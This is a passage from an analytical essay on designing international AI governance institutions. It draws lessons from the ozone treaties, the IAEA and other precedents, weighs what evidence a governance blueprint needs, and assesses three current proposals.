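The role of the leading powers is the hardest to generalize about. American support was important to the ozone agreements, and IAEA safeguards grew once both superpowers backed them. But the leading military powers also took part in the cyber and weapons talks, which let them block a stricter text. Chesterman notes that governments have tended to become less willing to accept even non-binding limits on autonomous weapons as they become more able to deploy them.

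A rule can start without some important states if they later have a reason to join, as China and India did with the Montreal Protocol. Weakening an agreement to bring in a powerful state is riskier. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement kept its legal obligations few so that the American president could join without Senate approval, but the United States later withdrew. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, use this example to illustrate a trade-off between how many states join and how much they commit to.

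There are too few cases to isolate any one condition, but the successes seem to have combined two. Someone controlled something the participants wanted, and a standing body could change the technical rules without restarting negotiations.

### Institutional speed and technical speed

The leading AI developers now release frontier models every few weeks or months. The UN's scientific panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months. If a rule takes *t* months to change and the doubling time is *d* months, task length grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in that time. The table assumes that one company releases a model every two months.

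| Procedure | Time | Releases by one company | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone adjustment, from adoption to legal force | 8 months | 4 | 2 to 4 times |
| NIH's first revision | 18 months | 9 | 6 to 23 times |
| Ship-safety amendment by tacit acceptance | 24 months | 12 | 11 to 64 times |
| CFC phase-out, from finding to obligation | 36 months | 18 | 35 to 512 times |
| IAEA model protocol | 72 months | 36 | More than 1,000 times |

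The last two rows extrapolate a long way from a short trend, so they are not reliable as forecasts. Even the first row is a problem, because an ozone adjustment normally takes at least a year from proposal to obligation, counting the notice period before the meeting.

Proposals for AI treaties have not solved the problem of keeping rules up to date. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, provides for a review conference three years after entry into force. It acknowledges that the interval may need to be shorter. The treaty's Executive Council could relax its thresholds only by consensus, which protects them from short-term pressure. If tightening them also required consensus, one member could keep an outdated threshold in place.

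Most of an institution does not need to change with each model release. Membership, voting rules, funding, protection for whistleblowers and the right to examine a model can stay the same for years if the drafters word them broadly. The IAEA's Board, for example, could extend its safeguards system without amending the agency's statute. The first system, approved in 1961, covered only reactors below 100 megawatts and called for a review after two years, in light of experience and new technology, according to Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020), in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*. The Board also found that the first part of its reforms after Iraq fell within the existing safeguards agreements, according to *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years*.

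Some work has to keep pace with model releases. A test for dangerous abilities loses value once models have seen it or can recognise it. Testers need access to a new model before the public gets it. A warning about an escaped agent or a newly found weakness may be useful only for hours. Diplomatic meetings could not make decisions on these matters in time, so technical staff would have to make them under authority that governments had granted beforehand.

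Risk thresholds are the hardest part because setting them requires both speed and political consent. A limit that stops a company from releasing a model could cost it a lot of money, so governments will be reluctant to leave that limit entirely to experts. They could set the level of harm they will not accept and let a technical body decide which test results indicate it. The level of harm should change slowly, but the choice of test results would probably need revision several times a year. NIH did something roughly similar when it kept the principle that precautions should match the risk but moved experiments from one level of precaution to another.

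### Maas's case for a fragmented architecture

Matthijs Maas of the Institute for Law & AI starts from the bodies that already exist, while many proposals for AI start from a single agency. In *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025), Maas argues that many approaches to AI will be too static unless they adapt to three kinds of change.

AI governance has to deal with three kinds of change. The first is in how people use AI. Maas would have regulators focus on the problem an algorithm creates, such as a security threat or a physical danger, rather than the algorithm itself, and choose legal tools to suit. The second is in law itself, since AI can expose gaps in existing rules, automate legal work, and help governments or others undermine a treaty. The third is in the international bodies that govern AI. Organisations that deal with trade, human rights, aviation, telecommunications and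 much else already cover it, so any new agency would overlap with existing ones.

*A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance* (Rayón-Viña, 2026) reports Maas's argument that a system of many bodies adapts better than a central one. Different bodies can try different responses, no single body is worth capturing, and new ideas can come from countries outside the main powers. Maas therefore offers a method rather than a fixed design. The method is to examine whether a new body is politically viable, what bodies already exist, whether they are drifting apart or together, what effects this has, and how governments could improve the whole system.

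Maas's earlier article with Peter Cihon and Luke Kemp contains some of the historical evidence. In 1947 it took 19 countries eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. A central AI body might be similarly slow to negotiate, and Cihon and colleagues add that a bad one could block better efforts for years. But their article is more balanced than Maas's book. They acknowledge that a central body would save money and have more political weight, and that scattered trade agreements took decades to come together in the World Trade Organization.

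The cases partly support Maas. When the nanotechnology dialogue drifted, the OECD could take up the testing work because it was a separate organisation with its own programme. Governments that could not ban landmines in one forum did so in another. But every evidence-based revision in the table took place within a single body that had authority over its own rules. Having many bodies made it easier to find one that could act, but such a body was still needed.

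Fragmentation also caused a problem in the ozone case. Cihon and colleagues point out that no body had authority over both the ozone and climate treaties to settle the conflict over HFCs, which the ozone parties eventually resolved themselves. States also don't benefit equally from a choice of forums. The United States has led most of the successful moves between forums, including the move of intellectual property from a UN trade body favoured by developing countries to the World Trade Organization.

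### Chesterman's reply

Chesterman admires the scope of Maas's book but objects to the word "we", which appears in it more than 400 times. In his view, writing about what "we" should do about AI hides the fact that governments, international bodies and companies have different powers and little reason to use them for a common end. Rayón-Viña makes a related criticism, that Maas says too little about who gains and who loses from each reform.

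The claim that design cannot be separated from power fits the failures well, explaining the veto dispute of 1946 and the resistance to a weapons treaty better than any fault in drafting does. Maas had conceded part of this in 2020, when he and his co-authors warned that the underlying problem might be geopolitical and that a central body might only add complexity. The claim fits ozone less well, because Britain and the United States accepted measures they had first opposed.

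Chesterman also holds that major institutional change requires a crisis, and Chatham House expects that durable AI governance may emerge only in response to one. That claim is too strong as a general rule, given the ozone treaties and NIH. It may still be right about institutions that would restrain powerful states, since in none of the cases did governments create one without a crisis.

Chesterman's most important argument concerns private companies. A few firms control the chips, cloud services, model development and deployment on which frontier AI depends. States can constrain those firms, as American export controls on chips show, but may not keep doing so. In January 2025 the Biden administration also restricted exports of the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of certain advanced models, but the next administration declined to enforce the rule. International texts are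 weaker still. In the Global Digital Compact, governments committed to making their digital laws comply with international law, but only "called on" companies to respect human rights.

In a dispute with the US Department of Defense in early 2026, Anthropic's chief executive asked that the military not use the company's Claude model for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance. Olivier Alais, a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School, observes that a company executive thus settled, for the time being, a major human-rights question that no multilateral body had resolved. The next executive could reverse the decision, which should worry even people who approve of it.

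Companies took decisive steps in the ozone case too. UNEP gives great weight to a change in 1986, when DuPont and an industry alliance began supporting global limits on CFCs. But DuPont could expect to sell substitutes once a treaty forced its customers to switch. A developer that delays a frontier model usually has nothing to sell in its place, and its rivals may use the time to overtake it.

Chesterman and Maas disagree more about aims than about structure. Neither work proposes a single world agency, though Chesterman had suggested one modelled on the IAEA in a 2021 article. Maas declines to name substantive goals because they may change over time. Chesterman wants red lines, especially against AI that people could not control or contain, and enough transparency to trace an AI system's actions to a person, company or state. The cases support Chesterman's approach. The ozone parties and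 the IAEA could change their methods partly because their purposes stayed fixed, and participants in the nanotechnology dialogue never agreed on a purpose.

### Where AI differs from all of them

Private control is a difference of degree, since companies also made CFCs and built reactors. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the literature, lists the prominent role of non-state actors among the common objections to copying the IAEA. The bigger difference is that AI companies hold much of the evidence as well as the product. Scientists could measure CFCs in the air without a manufacturer's permission, but a government usually needs a developer's cooperation to examine an unreleased model. This makes the objection about non-state actors harder to answer by changing a voting rule.

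AI is also harder to contain than enriched uranium, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and no inspector can collect the copies. Belfield reports that critics of an "IAEA for AI" therefore object that software is intangible. Recombinant DNA techniques spread quickly too, but researchers still needed laboratories and grants to use them. The nearest equivalents for AI are advanced chips and data centres, which inspectors can count. Controls on chips and data centres would mainly limit the training of new models and would do little about models that people have already downloaded.

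Like AI, CFCs and other ozone-depleting chemicals had many uses, and in the 1980s they were used in refrigerators, mattresses, car dashboards and dry cleaning. The parties could restrict the chemicals themselves and let manufacturers find replacements, so they did not have to regulate each product separately. AI's risky capabilities are harder to replace, because the skill that lets a model repair a software flaw also helps an attacker exploit it. Cihon and colleagues suggest narrowing the subject, for example to high-risk military applications or large-scale computing power.

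Disagreements about the risks of AI are also harder to settle with evidence. Ozone scientists disagreed for years about something that aircraft and satellites could measure, and the IAEA's inspectors could photograph magnets in Iraq. But some of the most serious claims about AI concern how future systems would behave with more ability and freedom than present ones have. Belfield also notes the objection that governments agreed far more about the nuclear danger in 1957 than they do about frontier AI today. A panel can narrow that disagreement by reporting what current models do, but nobody has yet found a measurement that would settle the argument about later models the way flights over Antarctica settled the one about chlorine.

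## What evidence a governance blueprint needs

Governments will have to judge proposals for AI institutions long before anyone settles the argument about future models. Writers often call such proposals blueprints, a word that should mean someone could build from the document. By that standard a governance blueprint has to specify six things:

1. Functions: what the institution will do, and what it may not do.
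2. Members: who can join, and what part companies play.
3. Voting rule: how many members must agree, and whether any of them has a veto.
4. Access to information: what the institution can demand, from whom, and what follows a refusal.
5. Funding: who pays, and whether a donor can stop paying after a decision it dislikes.
6. Revision procedure: who can propose a change, whom the change binds, and when.

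A rough test of whether a proposal is a blueprint is to give it to two teams of treaty drafters working separately. If one team designs an inspectorate and the other an annual conference, the proposal is not specific enough. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan of 1946 was very detailed about uranium mines, but it would have failed this test on voting and penalties.

A proposal must be fairly complete before anyone can say what would count as evidence for it, though even a complete proposal can be a bad one.

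### Analogies and traced cases

Analogy is the easiest kind of evidence to produce and probably the most common in AI governance. For example, some argue that because the IAEA inspects reactors, a similar agency could inspect data centres. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review by Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University, examines 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It also collects the objections to doing so: nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy; AI is digital and hard to detect; and nobody can predict its development very well.

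Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it gives people terms for describing strategic problems, helps them recognize plans that would fail, and makes radical proposals respectable enough to discuss. In one of the reviewed works, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as a way to preserve American dominance, and that rivals would see an AI plan the same way if it locked in one country's lead.

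These are good reasons to study nuclear history, but not to expect an AI inspectorate to work. Hatz also selected works that use the nuclear comparison, so the review cannot show whether comparisons with aviation or banking would have been more informative.

An analogy is stronger when someone measures the relevant feature in both cases, as Belfield does for nuclear and AI supply chains. Each of the goods that nuclear exporters jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on one to three companies. On this measure alone, AI looks easier to control than nuclear technology, at least while chips remain the bottleneck.

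Tracing a single case step by step can show how a result came about. Nine days after the Ozone Trends Panel reported, DuPont decided to stop making CFCs, which is decent evidence that a scientific finding influenced a company. But one case cannot show how often this happens. That requires comparing cases, including those where the talks failed. Such a comparison suggests that successful institutions had both something the participants wanted and a standing body able to change technical rules. But the cases are not a random sample, and with only a dozen that differ in many ways, the comparison cannot isolate a cause.

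### How choosing a success weakens the evidence

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much an example should change someone's mind:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false)

Suppose an official thinks there is a one in four chance, or odds of 1 to 3, that standing scientific panels make treaties more likely to tighten their rules. The official picks one treaty with a panel at random and finds that its parties did tighten the rules. Suppose also that this would happen 60% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. The finding is then three times as likely if the claim is true. Multiplying the odds by three gives 3 to 3, so the official should now put the chance at 50%.

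Suppose an advocate of panels searches several treaties and reports only a success. The chance of finding at least one success in *n* treaties is 1 − 0.4ⁿ if the claim is true and 1 − 0.8ⁿ if it is false.

| Treaties searched | Chance of finding a success if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20% | 3.00 | 50% |
| 5 | 99% | 67% | 1.47 | 33% |
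| 20 | Nearly 100% | 99% | 1.01 | 25% |

If the advocate searched twenty treaties to find a success, the official should barely change their view, because the advocate would almost certainly have found one whether or not their claim was true. The example may be just as impressive as before, but it was chosen differently.

A failure drawn at random would also have been informative, because failure is half as likely if the claim is true (40%) as if it is false (80%). The odds that the claim is true would have fallen to 1 to 6, or about 14%.

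The percentages are invented, and real treaties are not independent of one another, but the general point still holds. It applies in particular to the ozone treaties, which people who write about AI governance cite so often because they worked.

### Whether treaties achieve their aims

One way to avoid hand-picking examples is to gather every study that meets criteria fixed in advance. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) did this for treaties in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The work took ten years, according to Steven Hoffman's article for Democracy Without Borders. The team searched 11 databases, screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects. It then pooled the results of the 82 better studies in a meta-analysis.

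Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security mostly did not. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman tell policymakers that enforcement mechanisms could make treaties outside trade and finance more effective. The term can be broad, as *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the plan for a similar review, includes legal penalties, fines and public shaming.

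The study's account of how treaties work is slightly at odds with that advice. According to *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access*, Hoffman's team found that successful treaties work more through socialisation, in which governments come to accept new norms, than through slow legal processes. Perhaps the prospect of enforcement makes governments take a norm seriously from the start. But governments may accept enforcement mainly where they already intend to comply, in which case adding it to an unpopular treaty would achieve little.

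The result has other limits. There are more than 250,000 treaties, so the 224 studies can cover only a small fraction of them. Customs offices record trade every month, whereas governments that torture prisoners try to hide it, so part of the gap between the results for trade and human rights treaties may come from differences in measurement. Researchers also need non-members to compare with a treaty's members, and the Montreal Protocol leaves almost none because nearly every country belongs to it.

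When nearly every country has joined a treaty, researchers can test whether a trend changed after governments adopted it. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* used this method, called interrupted time series analysis, to study cigarette consumption. Global consumption was already falling, and the study found no significant change in the rate of decline after the treaty was adopted in 2003. This does not prove that the treaty had no effect, because the decline might have slowed without it.

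For AI, the synthesis is most useful as a starting estimate. The Council of Europe's AI convention is a human-rights treaty with no court or inspectors, which puts it in the group with the poorest record, so anyone who expects it to do better should explain why.

### Organisations that meet without achieving much

Treaties can fail while the organisations they created carry on. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), Julia Gray, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, studied 70 international organisations from 1948 to 2013, all of which had a secretariat and aimed at free trade among their members. She sorted them by whether they were active, according to a standard yearbook, and by whether their members traded with each other at least as much as one would expect from the size of their economies, the distance between them, and any shared border, language or colonial history.

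| Category | How Gray defined it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Alive | Active, and members trade at least as much as expected | About 52% |
| Zombie | Active, but members trade less than expected | Nearly 38% |
| Dead | Missing from the yearbook or listed as inactive | About 10% |

Most datasets record the Arab Maghreb Union simply as existing, although its activity has been uneven. Five North African states set it up around 1988, and it went dormant within months, though it kept convening meetings until 1994. It did not meet in full again until 2012.

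Gray argues that an organisation needs good staff and enough independence to use them. The Caribbean trade body CARICOM has its secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana, and struggled to fill senior posts there as the country grew poorer and the city more violent. Gray points out that Guyana was about as well off as its neighbours when CARICOM began, and that CARICOM's founders chose Georgetown to honour the country's prime minister. These facts count against a possible objection, that governments put a body in an unattractive city when they do not want much from it, which would make the location a symptom of the body's weakness rather than a cause.

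The 38% figure should be interpreted cautiously. Trade can fall short for reasons outside a secretariat's control, and a statistical model fitted to the average pair of countries will always overpredict trade for some groups. Organisations that found a different purpose also rate poorly under Gray's method. The Economic Community of West African States, for example, did little for trade but developed what many observers consider Africa's most effective peacekeeping arrangements. Finally, trade bodies may not resemble AI bodies at all.

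Gray's later essay *Life, Death, Inertia, Change* (2020) treats change as a separate outcome. In a policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray suggests comparing an organisation's current meetings and activities with its past ones, which a ministry could do without a trade model. Outright death is also more common over a longer period. *Death of international organizations* finds that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 no longer exist.

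A yearly meeting is thus poor evidence that an AI institution is succeeding. The staffing result, if it holds outside trade, also suggests that a blueprint should specify where the secretariat will be based, what it may decide on its own, and how it will recruit engineers whom AI companies can pay several times as much.

### Simulations, pilots and operating records

A simulation lets people try out an institution that does not exist yet. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise, players act as governments and companies racing to develop advanced AI. Its organisers reported in 2024 on 43 games, in which races were destabilising and cooperation between countries did much to avert disaster. But players had no money or elections at stake, and the organisers had written the rules of the game world. Mathematical models depend even more on the rules their makers choose. Hatz describes a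 model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety can increase the danger, because developers feel able to deploy less mature systems sooner. The model shows that this is possible, but not how likely it is.

Pilots test some of a blueprint's assumptions in practice. The AI safety institutes' joint tests, for example, showed that small differences in set-up could change a model's score, which nobody would have learned from a negotiation. But the participants in a pilot are usually volunteers with little to lose, and a procedure that works for them may fail with a company that wants to hide something.

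The best evidence is the institution's own operating record. In 2010 WHO adopted a voluntary code to discourage rich countries from draining poorer ones of doctors and nurses. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* reports interviews with people familiar with the policy in four high-income countries. Most said after eleven months, and again after four years, that the code had caused no significant change in policy or regulation. The researchers explained the lack of impact partly by saying that such agreements need incentives that match governments' own interests, a way to promote compliance, and well-funded groups that press for it. Interviews are a subjective measure, but the same result in two rounds is hard to dismiss. But governments can get an operating record only after they have built the institution.

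### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Researchers disagree about how much of this evidence governments should wait for. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025) argues that evidence should guide AI policy and that policy should also produce evidence. It recommends that governments encourage testing before release, require large developers to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release, and protect outside researchers who probe AI systems for faults.

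Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) worry that calls for more evidence can delay AI regulation. Their *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* describes how tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil-fuel companies in the 1980s used such calls to delay regulation of their own industries. A high standard of proof also leads governments to systematically neglect harms that are new, diffuse or hard to measure, because evidence of these harms will never meet the standard in time. They list 15 goals for regulation that would help people find and study AI risks, and they think governments can pursue these goals without proof of harm.

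The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest, since both recommend rules that make companies reveal what they know. They differ on what to do when nobody knows whether a model is dangerous. A reader of Bommasani and colleagues is likely to ask for a study first, while a reader of Casper and colleagues will ask who gains from the delay. The second question is hard to avoid because companies control the data, and a developer that refuses access to its models can truthfully say that no outsider has shown them to be unsafe.

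Both papers are mainly about evidence of risk, and there is even less evidence that remedies work. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, including laws, ethics codes, technical standards and voluntary commitments, and found that they "rarely measure real-world effectiveness". Some have no means of measurement, and others record only inputs, such as money spent or staff trained. The panel warned that governance could become symbolic as a result, and it is considering a separate brief on how to evaluate these instruments.

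### A standard that rises with cost and irreversibility

No single standard of proof can suit both a shared glossary and a power to halt the training of a model. The required evidence should rise with what a mistake would cost and how hard it would be to undo. Suppose a measure brings a net benefit *B* if it works and a loss *C* if it does not, and the chance that it works is *p*. It is worth adopting when

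*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

The official in the earlier example began at odds of 1 to 3, which makes *p* 25%. That is enough to justify any measure whose benefit would be more than three times the possible loss. A common form for reporting AI incidents might well qualify, since it costs little and governments can drop it. If the benefit and the loss are equal, the official needs better than even odds. *C* is larger when a rule is hard to reverse, because a bad rule that governments can cancel after a year does one year's damage, while one that needs every party's consent to amend may do damage for decades.

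In practice, the evidence required should rise roughly with how much a measure restricts developers. For glossaries, registers and incident forms, a sensible argument and a fair analogy should be enough. A duty to let testers examine a model before release may delay a valuable product, so its supporters should be able to cite a pilot and a comparison that includes failures. An international power to stop training or deployment would need all of that, plus an operating record from a weaker version and a workable way to revise or end the power.

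Waiting has to meet the same standard. If inaction could lead to irreversible harm, avoiding that harm is part of *B*, and the threshold falls. This is the right result, but it makes the rule easy to abuse. Anyone who fears human extinction can make *B* so large that almost any measure passes, including two measures that contradict each other. The formula is therefore more useful for ranking remedies than for deciding whether to act.

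Casper and colleagues might object that companies would exploit the ladder by exaggerating their costs, which they know better than any regulator. Governments could partly address this by counting missing evidence against whoever withholds it. For example, they need not accept a developer's estimate of what a delay would cost if the developer will not show testers the evidence for it.

Most of the steps in protecting against a catastrophe are ordinary ones, such as noticing an unreported training run or getting a warning to another government. People can rehearse these steps in a pilot, even though no pilot can reproduce a catastrophe that has never happened.

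Collingridge raises the objection with the least satisfactory answer. Even measures that are easy to adopt and reverse become entrenched as staff and companies adapt to them, and governments may be content to stop at the first step. Expiry dates would help only partly.

### Three proposals against the criteria

The proposals below differ in ambition, and only Belfield's describes inspections in much detail. The second comes from New York University (NYU) and the third from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation.

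| | IAEA for AI | NYU roadmap | UN-centred framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | Set standards, monitor compliance, share benefits | Negotiate a framework with six annexes | 25 mechanisms, from early warning to emergency action |
| Members | Grows out of the safety institutes and summits | All UN members | All UN members |
| Voting rule | None in the five-phase outline | None given for the negotiation | Favours consensus |
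| Access to information | Usage reports, remote checks on chips, trial audits | Disclosure thresholds, still to be drafted | Companies assess risks and share the results |
| Funding | None in the five-phase outline | Voluntary contributions and a possible trust fund | Development funds through the UN and development banks |
| Revision | Grows phase by phase | None given | Periodic review of safety standards |

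### An IAEA for AI

Belfield describes an International AI Agency that would begin with the safety institutes' tests of new models and end with trial inspections of data centres. A companion agreement would let countries import advanced chips only if the agency had certified their regulation. The proposal thus offers participants something they want and could lose, which many AI forums do not.

Belfield relies mostly on the nuclear analogy for evidence and defends it against critics. Belfield argues that testing will produce the evidence governments need to agree on the danger. Software is intangible, but Belfield points out that training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of equipment and electricity, both of which inspectors can find. Some critics also call the IAEA a failure, but Belfield reports that it has been remarkably successful according to most assessments. This is a fair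 defense of the IAEA's record on declared nuclear material, but much less so of its record on North Korea.

The proposed route to the agency has held up less well. It relied on the AI summits to agree on risk thresholds, but they dropped the subject. Belfield also assumed that computing power would keep driving progress, and conceded that the case would be much weaker if developers found more efficient methods or spread training across many sites. A rival design by Trager and colleagues would certify each country's regulation, roughly as international aviation does, and leave inspections to national authorities. It requires less of governments, which could back it with trade restrictions, including controls on exports of specialised hardware to uncertified countries.

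Remote monitoring is the part most ready for a pilot. Under one scheme Belfield cites, an auditor sends coded challenges to chips picked at random. A chip that does not answer in time may be in use for an unreported training run. If 1% of the chips in a data centre were secretly in use, 300 challenges would catch at least one about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But if one chip in a thousand fails to answer for innocent reasons, the same challenges would raise at least one false alarm about 26% of the time.

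Only a trial can measure the auditors' real error rate. Two governments could each offer a data centre and let its operator start hidden training runs on days unknown to the auditors. The trial should count the runs detected, the false alarms, and any commercial secrets leaked. A good result would justify a larger trial, but it would not show that a government with something to hide would let the auditors in.

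### NYU's roadmap for the Global Dialogue

*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) gives a fuller plan for the framework instrument that NYU's Center on International Cooperation proposed for the Global Dialogue. It divides the work into managing risks, distributing rewards and aligning rules. The six annexes would cover tests for frontier models, the integrity of public information, access to computing power, government use of AI, compatibility between national rules, and coordination among institutions. Governments would spend six months on scope, a year on detail and six months negotiating a text, with help from a small secretariat.

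This describes a process well, but it isn't yet a blueprint. That is partly by design, because the last annex would offer governments a choice among a council, a coordinating group of UN agencies and an observatory. The two drafting teams could return with any of the three.

The evidence for the blueprint is thin. Camelli and de Mooij write that climate change, migration and health "advanced only when scattered initiatives were brought together", and cite the Paris Agreement, the UN's migration compact and WHO's pandemic agreement. Governments adopted all three, so a fair test would also include large packages that collapsed, and would ask whether the successful ones changed anything afterwards. Trade talks have taken much longer when they involved more parties and subjects, which also counts against a 24-month timetable. The plan would also have the UN's scientific panel define testing protocols,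 which goes beyond the panel's mandate to inform governments without prescribing policy.

Camelli and de Mooij wanted the first Dialogue to settle on the three pillars and confirm the six annexes. It ended instead with the co-chairs' summary, whose areas of convergence are much more general.

The annex on compatible rules could still be tested separately. Regulators from five countries at different income levels could assess one hospital AI system using the same documents and test results, recording every extra test they felt they had to require and why. If each regulator repeated most of the work, a global template would save very little, and governments would have learned this without negotiating the other five annexes. If the regulators accepted most of the file, governments could use it as a model. Either way, the trial would cost little and be easy to reverse, so the evidence so far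 is enough to justify it, though not the whole package.

### The UN-centred safety framework

Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the programme behind the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). Its contributors include people from Alibaba, Tencent and several European universities. The framework proposes a platform, mandated by the UN General Assembly, that would coordinate existing bodies, set standards and have some oversight powers. International conventions could gradually make its rules binding.

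An appendix lists 25 mechanisms and pairs each with experience from another field. The range is impressive, but the evidence for most of them is an analogy a few words long. Some of the pairs don't match. The emergency mechanism would let countries act together to suspend risky experiments, halt the deployment of a model or freeze financial flows, but its precedent is WHO's emergency committee, which advises the director-general on recommendations that governments are free to ignore. The appendix cites the World Trade Organization as a precedent for settling disputes, although the WTO's appeals body stopped functioning in December 2019 after the United States blocked the appointment of new members.

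The World Internet Conference would have made better use of those cases by presenting them as warnings. The preference for consensus creates a similar problem, because a country whose company had caused an emergency could delay the response. The platform would therefore need some power to act without that country's agreement. Governments are unlikely to grant that power on the basis of an analogy.

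Nobody could pilot 25 mechanisms at once. Early warning is a sensible first choice, because the others depend on somebody finding out that something has gone wrong. The IAEA already runs exercises in which governments practise reporting a nuclear accident, and an AI exercise could work the same way. Organisers would give one government's officials a fictional incident, such as an AI agent spreading through foreign power companies' networks, without telling the other participants when it would start. They would measure how long the warning took to arrive, whether its technical details were good enough to act on, and what the first government held back. The United States and China would need to take part for the result to mean much, and they could run the same exercise on the incident channel they are setting up.
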